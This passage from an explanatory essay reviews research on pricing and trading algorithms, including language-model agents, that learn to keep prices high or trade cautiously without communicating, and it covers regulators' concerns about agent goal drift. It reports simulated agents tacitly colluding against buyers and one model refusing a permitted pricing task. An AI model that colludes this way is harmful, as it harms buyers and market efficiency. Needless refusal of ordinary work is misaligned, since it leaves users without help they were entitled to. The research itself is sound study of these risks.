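The Bank of England has since become more specific. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers, especially if their goals have drifted from what their owners or regulators intended. She suggested that markets might need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty models cause a meltdown. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for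 AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's financial-stability committee, has been warning about trading agents since at least 2024, but in October 2025 he told Parliament that AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk for now (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a speech in November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A loss of liquidity would resemble the second phase of the May 2010 flash crash, when firms that normally stood ready to trade withdrew together.

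The Bank is running simulated markets with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, to find out which features of agents lead to herding. In this project, called Logos, AI agents act as portfolio managers.

*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that many people who trade for a living think such agents are "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026 supports them for now. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set limits,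 and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

But agents do not need broad autonomy to sell at the same time. In Kohli's simulation, they mostly do so because they follow fixed risk rules, which is closer to what 46% of firms already allow than to the broad autonomy that 2% allow. The 46% figure covers every kind of task, though, and Breeden said in June that trading firms were using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research.

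## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn to coordinate

The agents in Kohli's simulation sell at the same time because people gave them similar risk rules. Learning algorithms start with no rules about their rivals, yet in many simulations they end up charging more than competing sellers would. Economists disagree about whether these algorithms have learned to collude or merely failed to learn to compete.

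### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. In a pricing game, the state is usually the set of prices that the sellers charged in the previous round. Each cell holds an estimate of all the profit that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later profit counting for less. Every round has four steps:

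1. The algorithm finds the row for the current state.
2. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. These random choices, known as exploration, give actions that look bad another chance.
3. It receives its profit and observes the new state.
4. It revises the estimate for the action it has just taken and leaves every other cell alone.

The revision follows this rule:

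new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, π the profit and *s*′ the new state. The last term is the highest estimate in the new state's row, and δ is the weight on next round's earnings, as before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

Take the two sellers from the earlier table, who each earn 150 a round at the monopoly price, while a lone undercutter earns 220. Let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.95. Both sellers charged the monopoly price last round. In that state, one seller's table values staying at the monopoly price at 2,850 and undercutting at 2,900, so it undercuts and earns 220. In the new state, the best estimate in its table is 2,600. The revised value of undercutting is

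0.85 × 2,900 + 0.15 × (220 + 0.95 × 2,600) = 2,465 + 403.5 = 2,868.5

If the same thing happens again, the estimate drops to about 2,842. That is below 2,850, so the seller goes back to the monopoly price. The algorithm's table records only that poor rounds tend to follow an undercut, and it has no concept of retaliation.

### Two algorithms in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. Demand followed the formula and values given earlier, so the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The algorithms chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. Each state consisted only of the two prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 states. With 15 possible prices in each state, each algorithm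 had 3,375 cells to fill in its Q-table.

At first the algorithms chose every price at random, but they did so less often as the rounds went on. In the most closely studied version, the share of random choices halved about every 173,000 rounds. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session counted as settled once neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions settled, after about 400,000 rounds when there was little random exploration and after several million when there was a lot.

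The profit-gain index averaged 0.85, close to the level of a perfect cartel. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when the researchers varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded. But both algorithms settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the others, they charged different prices or cycled through a series of prices.

High profits also survived most changes to the market:

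| Change to the market | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 0.85 |
| One seller has half the other's costs | 0.76 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| A rival enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

Profits came close to the competitive level when the algorithms couldn't remember past prices and so couldn't respond to a price cut. Profits also fell when the algorithms were impatient. With δ at 0.35, the index was 0.16, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 0.12 of that. Cartel theory predicts both results.

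To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single round, then let it return to its own strategy. The rival cut its price in response. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whether the original cut was large or small. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The undercut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

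After a small price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshoot makes sense as part of a punishment, but would not occur if the system were only drifting back to its resting point.

### How long learning takes

With mid-range settings, the algorithms needed 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that reprices every hour would take 97 years to complete that many. With the service that reacts within 90 seconds, it would take about two and a half years, if costs, products and competitors stayed the same. For much of that time, the shop would also be losing money on random prices.

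Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that profits begin to rise well before the algorithms settle on a strategy. Firms could also train their algorithms in a simulation before using them. Chess and Go programs can learn this way because what they learn works against any opponent, but a pricing algorithm has to coordinate with a particular rival. Different pairs may coordinate in different ways, so what an algorithm learns in simulation may not carry over to the market.

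The researchers therefore gave new partners to algorithms that had settled. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the drop in less than a tenth of the original 97 years, though that could still be nearly a decade. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that when Eschenbaum and colleagues ran a similar test with learning switched off, prices returned to the competitive level on average.

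Faster learning algorithms might need less time to coordinate. The review *Algorithmic collusion* describes a 2021 study by Hettich in which a version of Q-learning with a neural network seemed to start colluding sooner than ordinary Q-learning, although it earned lower profits. Commercial pricing software may work differently from both. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, so these learning times are a poor guide to how quickly commercial software could coordinate. Slow learning is less of an obstacle in securities markets, where millions of rounds could fit into days or hours.

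### Collusion or bad learning

A more basic objection is that the algorithms may charge high prices because they learned badly. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied algorithms that maximize only current profit, so the threat of later punishment can't affect their prices. Prices were high when each algorithm learned only from the price it had charged. Such an algorithm may try a low price once, when it happens to earn little, and never try it again. When each algorithm also calculated what every other price would have earned in the same round, prices fell to the competitive level.

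Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the two groups' algorithms explore differently. Some explore mechanically, starting with very optimistic estimates for every price and switching whenever a price earns less than estimated. Calvano and colleagues maintain that algorithms that explore at random do learn real collusion. The distinction is fair, but it means that a high profit-gain index isn't enough to tell which kind of learning produced it. In the 2020 experiments, algorithms that started with high estimates and never explored at random colluded almost perfectly by that measure.

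Abada and Lambin also attributed collusion to insufficient exploration. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that later work by Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learning algorithms that explored enough. However, within the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, more exploration tended to go with slightly higher profits, so increasing exploration does not reliably prevent collusion.

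Banchio and Mantegazza use the term "spontaneous coupling" for a process by which algorithms with no memory can keep prices high together. Suppose two algorithms both charge a low price. Each keeps lowering its estimate of what the low price is worth, while its estimate for the high price stays the same. Eventually both estimate that the high price is worth more, and they switch to it at around the same time. The high price then earns well because the rival is charging it too. If only one had switched, it would have lost its customers and soon switched back. Prices stay high without any retaliation because the algorithms make the same mistakes at the same time.

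Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel showed that the forced undercut, which had seemed to show one algorithm punishing another, is not conclusive evidence of punishment. Strategies with no punishment scheme can produce the same pattern, in which the rival cuts its price, both prices recover and the undercut is unprofitable. They argued that a proper test has to consider every way of deviating, and carried one out for a market with only two possible prices.

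Lopes de Moraes and De Losso managed this for all 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same simulated market, switched off learning and examined the finished strategies. Prices were high, and a forced one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as in the original study. Other tests fitted the idea of punishment less well:

- When they forced an algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival usually cut its price just as it did after an undercut. A cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more.
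- In 914 pairs, play returned to the same prices (or the same cycle) from every one of the 225 states. The recovery after an undercut would therefore have followed any other disturbance too.
- They matched each algorithm with a program that charges a high price until someone undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the algorithms had undercut it and lost its cooperation for good.
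- They calculated the most profitable way to play against each algorithm's partner. It earned 17.5% more on average than what the algorithm was doing. In only one pair were both algorithms already playing as well as they could.

The algorithms' responses make a single undercut unprofitable, but a longer pricing plan that accounts for the rival's reactions would be profitable. Neither algorithm finds such a plan, because both have stopped exploring by then. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that nothing enforces the high prices and that they last because neither algorithm departs from them.

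This conflicts with the original study, which found that each algorithm played its best response in about half of the sessions and that there was little scope to exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check looked only at one-step changes. They also trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million rounds, with regular restarts, whereas the original study trained its pairs until they settled. The gap remained when they trained five pairs until they settled, with the best plan gaining 10.4%, though five pairs is a small sample.

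The overshooting after small cuts still needs an explanation, because it rules out a smooth drift back to the old prices. But an algorithm's table need not be smooth. If most unfamiliar states lead to low prices first, then small cuts, large cuts and price rises would all set off a similar fall.

The evidence now favours a weaker claim than the one Calvano and colleagues made. Q-learning algorithms reliably learn to charge customers high prices in this market, and their reactions discourage the simplest form of cheating. But a rival that could plan ahead would often do better by breaking the pattern.

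The result also depends on how many prices the algorithms can choose from. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use an index based on prices instead of profits, and it falls from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200. They kept the amount of training the same, so with more prices, each cell in an algorithm's table was updated fewer times on average. Even so, prices stayed above the competitive level. Mathematical work is beginning to explain why. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and calculates a minimum probability that this will happen. The proof covers any number of firms and any finite list of prices.

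### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that sellers can keep prices high without threatening to punish undercutting, even when each seller maximises its own profit. Many economists had assumed that high prices required either threats or a failure to maximise profit. If that were so, regulators could concentrate on threats, because firms would sooner or later replace software that earned less than it could.

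In their model, one seller adopts an algorithm with a "no-regret" guarantee. In the long run, such an algorithm earns the seller about as much as the best single price would have, given the prices its rival actually charged. Many standard learning methods have this seemingly harmless property. The other seller then chooses its pricing to do well against that algorithm. Prices end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller optimises badly or ignores its rival's prices.

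Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing. Each round, one customer arrives who is willing to pay up to $100 and buys from the cheaper shop. Ordinary competition would push the price down to almost zero. The first shop uses a no-regret algorithm. The second sets its prices at random, ignoring the first shop's prices. It charges $100 in 37% of rounds and between $37 and $100 in the rest, with probabilities chosen so that every price in this range earns the first shop about the same. The first shop makes the sale 74% of the time at $50 and 37% of the time at just under $100, so it earns about $37 a round on average at either price. If the second shop adjusts the probabilities to slightly favour the high price, the algorithm will settle just under $100.

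The second shop then makes the sale in the other 63% of rounds, at an average price of $58, so it also earns about $37 a round. The customer pays about $74 on average.

The second shop could sell more by always charging less, and the only thing restraining it is that the algorithm would gradually learn to charge less too. This adjustment is hard to call a threat, since any competent pricing program adjusts to the prices it faces, and a regulator could hardly ban it without banning learning. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also found a pair of strategies that keep prices near the monopoly level without explicit threats, and neither seller could gain by switching algorithms.

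The second shop needs to know roughly how the first shop's algorithm learns, and the first shop has to keep using that algorithm. Prices can also end up high when sellers are less sophisticated. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines sellers that repeatedly estimate demand from their own data and then charge the price that looks best. If they use the wrong model of demand, prices can stay high even when no seller punishes another for undercutting.

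This can happen when the sellers' prices tend to move together. In the earlier example, where each seller sells 1 − *p* + *r* units, raising *p* by 1 reduces a seller's sales by one unit, and the competitive price is 1. Suppose that whenever one seller raises its price by 1, the other's price rises by 1/3. A seller that leaves its rival's price out of the analysis will think that the increase reduced its sales by only two-thirds of a unit, so it will underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. If both sellers do this, they end up charging 1.5.

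Researchers disagree about how easily prices become linked in this way. Hansen and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms came to experiment with prices in step when there was little noise in their profits. Light and Wang, and separately Yang and colleagues, found that prices became competitive when sellers experimented independently, and stayed high only if the sellers' experiments were correlated or the sellers imitated each other. Algorithms that experiment on a fixed schedule may therefore be riskier than ones that experiment at random, especially if many sellers buy the same software.

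### German petrol stations

The best field evidence is still the study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. They had very detailed price data because the stations have to report their price changes to a public database. They looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If several of these measures shifted at about the same time, they counted the station as an adopter of algorithmic pricing.

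Changes in local competition might also have led stations to adopt the software, rather than the other way around. The researchers therefore looked at how many other stations of the same brand had adopted it. If many had, headquarters had probably encouraged adoption for reasons that had little to do with competition on one particular street.

In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted a pricing algorithm. When both did, the 28% rise mentioned earlier began only about a year after the second adoption, which suggests that the algorithms first had to learn something about each other. A difference in speed alone is also hard to reconcile with this pattern, because one fast seller is enough to raise prices in Brown and MacKay's model.

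But nobody outside the companies has seen what the software learned. The researchers could not force a station to cut its price for a day and watch what its rival did. The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have stopped trying low prices, as happened in many of the simulations. Both stations may also have bought the same product, with similar settings and errors. Some stations the researchers identified as adopters may not have used the software, although random mistakes of this kind would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

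### Traders that hold back

Traders can collude too, by buying or selling less than they otherwise would. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $10 more than its market price, and each 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| What the speculators do | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 333 | $6.67 | $1,111 |
| Act as a cartel | 250 | $5.00 | $1,250 |

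If one of them sticks to 250 shares, the other can buy 375 and earn about $1,406, so the temptation to cheat is the same as among shops. But the damage differs, because a cartel of speculators makes everyone else trade at a less accurate price. The price reflects only half of the speculators' information under a cartel, compared with two-thirds under competition.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a fuller version of this market with Q-learning algorithms as the speculators. In each round, the speculators learn the true value of a new asset and place their orders, while noise traders buy or sell at random. A market maker sees the total of these orders but not who placed them, and sets a price that keeps both its pricing errors and its own stock of the asset small. "Information-insensitive" investors take the other side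 of many trades. They don't follow the news, but buy when the price is below the asset's expected long-term value and sell when it is above.

The algorithms earned more than competing traders would in a wide range of conditions, in two different ways.

When there is little noise and the information-insensitive investors are important, the algorithms learn to punish aggressive trading. Their inputs include the last price and the last true value, but not each other's orders. They learn to hold back after the price responds moderately to news, which probably means everyone held back, and to trade aggressively after a large response, which probably means someone traded aggressively. This punishment lowers everyone's profit for a while.

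The trading algorithms learn to coordinate without reasoning about each other. During early exploration, aggressive trading looks best because it does well against rivals that trade at random. As exploration fades, they all trade aggressively and their estimates of its value fall. Occasional random choices then show that holding back earns more in the rounds after a moderate price move. Once they all hold back in those rounds, price moves stay moderate, so the same state keeps recurring. After large moves, aggressive trading still has the highest estimated value in their tables, and this serves as the punishment.

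When there is a lot of noise, prices reveal too little for learned punishment to work. The algorithms still trade cautiously, because they share a learning bias. Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order and the noise traders happen to buy too. The price rises sharply and the algorithm loses heavily, so it rates large orders poorly and rarely tries them again. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the algorithm makes a large profit and rates large orders too highly. But it then keeps placing them, and further experience corrects the mistake. Only the pessimistic errors last, so every algorithm ends up trading too cautiously, and together they profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and call learned punishment "artificial intelligence".

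| Change in the market | Where algorithms learn to punish | Where they share a learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer speculators | More collusion | More collusion |
| Less noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More patient algorithms | More collusion | Little effect |

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026), a summary for a European Central Bank publication, reports profits well above the competitive level when noise is low and when it is high, but not in between. At intermediate levels, prices seem to be too noisy for punishment but not noisy enough to produce a strong bias. The high profits under high noise also show a limit of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result that noisy prices make collusion impossible. Their argument applies to firms that need to detect cheating, which algorithms don't need to do if they have stopped trading aggressively.

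In both cases the market becomes less liquid, so trading costs more, and prices become less informative and stray further from true values. Dou and colleagues point out in a 2024 version of the paper that learned punishment partly undermines itself. It works only if prices are informative enough to reveal what the other speculators did, but the speculators make prices less informative by holding back.

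Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues accept that the shared learning bias may not count as collusion in the sense that Calvano and colleagues use. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, and other investors lose from inaccurate prices whatever the name. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. If regulators made it harder for traders to infer each other's orders, traders might be less able to punish each other, but the extra noise could make the learning bias worse.

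No one knows whether any of this happens in real markets, because no public data show which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, since being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. But trading firms may use quite different algorithms from those tested, and the simulated market has no clever competitor that looks for speculators who trade too cautiously and could buy the shares they leave behind.

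### Planning agents and trend followers

The algorithms in that study react to what has just happened. In a second paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their trading algorithms a planning module, which lets them anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. The University of Pennsylvania's business school presented the 2025 working paper to a wider audience in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026).

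The market now includes trend followers, who buy when the price rises and sell when it falls, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited capital. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $110. Competing speculators would buy until the price approached $110, but the planning agents keep buying together beyond that point. The rise attracts trend followers, who push the price up further, perhaps to $120, and the agents gradually sell to them before the price falls back to $110. After bad news they can do the reverse. Goldstein reports that neither competing traders nor the simpler reactive algorithms behaved this way.

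Creating a bubble and selling into it is harder to coordinate than holding back. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons. Once the price is well above the true value, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others, so the plan may fail just as it becomes profitable. And if a bubble doesn't form because one agent failed to buy, the others have no good way to punish that agent. The agents nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using a more complicated version of the price triggers described above. When trend followers strongly influenced prices, the agents settled on this strategy, which made the market considerably more fragile.

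The result depends on trend followers who never learn. People who repeatedly bought near the top would eventually lose their money or change their strategy, and arbitrageurs with more capital would sell sooner. But many real investors follow trends, including funds that do so by rule, and new ones can replace those who give up. The planning agents create price swings because they profit from them, unlike the agents in Kohli's simulation, which mostly made existing falls worse.

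## Language models that set prices

Researchers have tested pricing agents based on language models in simulated markets where sellers observe only prices and their own sales and can't message each other. These agents have settled on high prices in fewer than 20 rounds, whereas Q-learning algorithms need hundreds of thousands.

### One round of pricing

The language models in these tests keep no memory from one round to the next, so the software around them has to supply everything they need each time. In the design of Fish and colleagues, which most later studies adapt, the prompt contains:

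- the goal, which is to maximise the user's profit in the long run
- the cost of each unit and a price that no customer would exceed
- a record of up to 100 past rounds, with the agent's own price, sales and profit and its rival's price
- two files that the agent wrote in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights.

The agent writes out its reasoning about the data, rewrites both files and chooses a price. The new files replace the old ones, so it has to copy over anything worth keeping. It isn't given the demand formula or told that its rival is also a program.

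In one example, an agent with no data planned to attract customers with a "loss leader" at $1.50, which was actually above its cost of $1 per unit. Its rival charged $2.76, so the agent sold 87.58 units and earned a profit of $43.79. For the second round, its only evidence was the two prices, its sales and profit, and its own notes.

### From one seller to two

Fish and colleagues first tested whether language models could price a product with no competitor, since a model that can't do this is of little use for studying competition. They tested five models available in late 2023, each in three runs of 300 rounds. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in every run, usually within 100 rounds. Claude Instant settled on wrong prices, and GPT-3.5 usually didn't settle on a price. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, and Llama 2 never answered in the required format. In a separate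 test, GPT-4 found the right price in all 12 runs when it had access to its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after each round.

Two GPT-4 agents then competed in the market described earlier, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In both, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many strategies. In the "profit wording", they also told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the "sales wording", they allowed risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume.

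Prices ended up above the competitive level with both wordings. With the sales wording, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the profit-gain index was about 0.55. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a cartel's.

The sales wording gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting usually sells more, agents with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on. Prompt wording seems to have had a similar effect in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally and, in theory, should each have bid its full value. Agents earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt mentioned that low bids cost less, and 0.6% when it mentioned that high bids win more often.

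A shop owner could easily write the profit wording without meaning any harm. Asking the model about collusion wouldn't help much either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT running GPT-4 in October 2024, it answered that it would not help a user collude.

Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when the two products differed in quality. When one agent had the profit wording and the other had the sales wording, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the profit wording charged more than the other and earned less.

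These experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit wording, using GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released in December 2025. The average price was 1.79 and the profit-gain index was about 0.43. OpenAI has released newer models since.

### Notes about price wars

The agents' plans suggest that they may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and 60% of the 221 came from agents given the profit wording.

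To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights and let it choose a price again. Its price was 0.039 higher on average, compared with a gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Deleting the insights can't explain both results, so the plans influence the price. But the effect was small, and an agent might follow a sentence in its plan without expecting any particular reaction from its rival.

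The retaliation described in the notes was mild. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the profit wording charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and an agent with the sales wording charged about a fifth of a cent less. If both sellers charge 1.80 in this market, a seller that drops to 1.65 for one round earns about 11% more in that round. It would later lose less than half of that gain if its rival responded as weakly as the agents did.

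Agents might react more strongly to a large, deliberate price cut than these averages suggest. Calvano and colleagues forced such a cut in their Q-learning experiments, but Fish and colleagues did not. The evidence that agents write about price wars and set prices accordingly is therefore stronger than the evidence that a cut would start a price war.

### More sellers, and less similar ones

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested an open DeepSeek reasoning model in the same market, with 10 runs for each variation. Their prompt stated how much weight the agent should put on future profit. Two agents with a weight of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, while two with a weight of zero settled at the competitive price of 1.47.

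That fits cartel theory, but an instruction to favor earlier profit may have to be blunt to lower prices. When Fish and colleagues added to the prompt's sales wording that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, GPT-4's prices didn't fall, and its plans mentioned price wars more often.

Some differences between the two sellers also lowered prices:

| Two sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 |
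| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning algorithm that is still learning | 1.58, never settled |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 1.51, never settled |
| Both patient, one based on a model less than half the size | 1.78 |

In a typical run with unequal information, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55. The difference in model size hardly changed the outcome, although prices took more than twice as long to settle.

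Adding sellers made it harder to keep prices high, but less so than the published percentages suggest. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and by that measure five sellers charge only 3% too much. But the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. The demand formula gives these benchmarks:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Agents' average price | Monopoly price |
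|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.10 |

Five sellers charged about 15% more than the competitive price. Their prices never settled, however, and the figure in the table is the average of the lowest price in the final round. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, but agents could also have chosen that round number without knowing anything about demand.

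Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each, and got more extreme results. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price, and two impatient ones charged 1.05, barely above cost. Agents that differed in patience or information again charged less than two patient, fully informed agents, but their prices, about 2.00 and 2.09 respectively, were still above the monopoly price.

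### Markets with several model families

Competing firms will often buy models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set up markets with four sellers using the cheapest models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Each model had reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee tested eleven combinations, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

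| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
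| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers earned less than competing sellers would, mostly because they charged too much. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and many customers stopped buying. On average, buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel, even though the sellers' profits alone would have made the market look competitive.

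Gemini was the price leader and opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude always opened at 2.50. Prices then usually fell for up to 30 rounds and stopped. Because Gemini started and stopped highest, markets that included it tended to end up with higher prices, except when all four models were present. DeepSeek pulled prices down. In the first 30 rounds, it cut its price after 63% of new undercuts by a rival. GPT kept adjusting its price, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop most markets from settling.

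Sellers that led on price earned less than the rivals that undercut them. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. In the paired markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned slightly more than Gemini, and GPT earned less than any partner. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the agent with the profit wording also lost out to a rival that charged less.

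The evidence for any single mixture is weak because, on Lee's main statistical test, none of the seven mixed markets differs reliably from the average of its parts after correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking of the four models will also soon be out of date. But these results leave buyers little reason to rely on a variety of models for protection. In the experiments so far, differences in what agents can see and how patient they are have lowered prices more consistently than differences in the models they run on.

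### Instructions improved by another model

Developers increasingly use language models to improve the instructions of other agents. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) applies this method to two sellers based on GPT-5.2. The sellers competed for 30 rounds in each of four markets. Another model then read the records and rewrote the sellers' shared instructions to raise their combined profit. This process ran three times.

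Combined profit hardly changed, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its share under a monopoly. The new instructions had similar effects in four markets that were not used to optimise them. The instructions were to keep a stable distance from competitors' prices, avoid ties and back away quickly from any price at which sales suddenly dropped.

Both sellers followed the same instructions, which the model had tuned on both sellers' records to benefit them jointly. Independent competitors would not normally set prices this way, but customers of the same pricing software company might do something similar if the company improved one set of instructions using all their results.

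### Dividing up the products

Competitors can also avoid competing with each other by selling different goods. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two agents decided how much of two goods to produce over 50 rounds. In the main version, one agent could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other agent's costs were reversed. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity produced of that good.

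If the firms compete, each sells both goods at a price of about 63 and earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only the good that costs it less to produce, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm that then went back into its rival's market would earn an extra 200 at first, but if this restarted full competition, it would earn 356 less in every later round than if the markets had stayed divided.

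Lin and colleagues tested six models, all now old. Many divided the market, but only a few also cut production enough to hurt buyers. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each agent became the only seller of one good, and buyers' total benefit fell to about 73% of the competitive level. Agents never returned to a market they had left.

Some specialisation is efficient when each firm has a cost advantage in one good, and even competing firms would partly specialise. But GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when their costs differed by only 1. Lin and colleagues think the agents stayed out of each other's markets because they expected retaliation, but an agent that merely kept following its last plan would also have stayed out.

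### Strategy, textbooks or habit

It is still unclear why the agents set high prices. They may be working out how rivals will respond, repeating ideas about pricing from textbooks and business articles, or staying close to the prices they already see.

In Keppo and colleagues' main results, the agents appear to set prices strategically. Prices fell when the agents had no reason to consider the future, and also when one of them couldn't see its rival's prices. Habit alone wouldn't explain why patience affected prices. But economics textbooks teach that patient firms can collude and impatient ones can't, so a model might also behave this way because it learned that pattern from its training text.

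The low prices of the impatient GPT-5-mini agents suggest that they may have been following textbook economics. In the standard textbook result, firms selling identical products end up charging a price equal to cost, and the agents' price of 1.05 was close to that. In this market, though, some customers prefer one seller even when the other is a little cheaper, so a seller whose rival charged 1.05 could have more than tripled its immediate profit by charging about 1.33. The DeepSeek model also used textbook language when it was the only seller. It settled near the most profitable price and explained this by "equating marginal revenue and marginal cost", although nobody had given it the demand formula needed to calculate marginal revenue.

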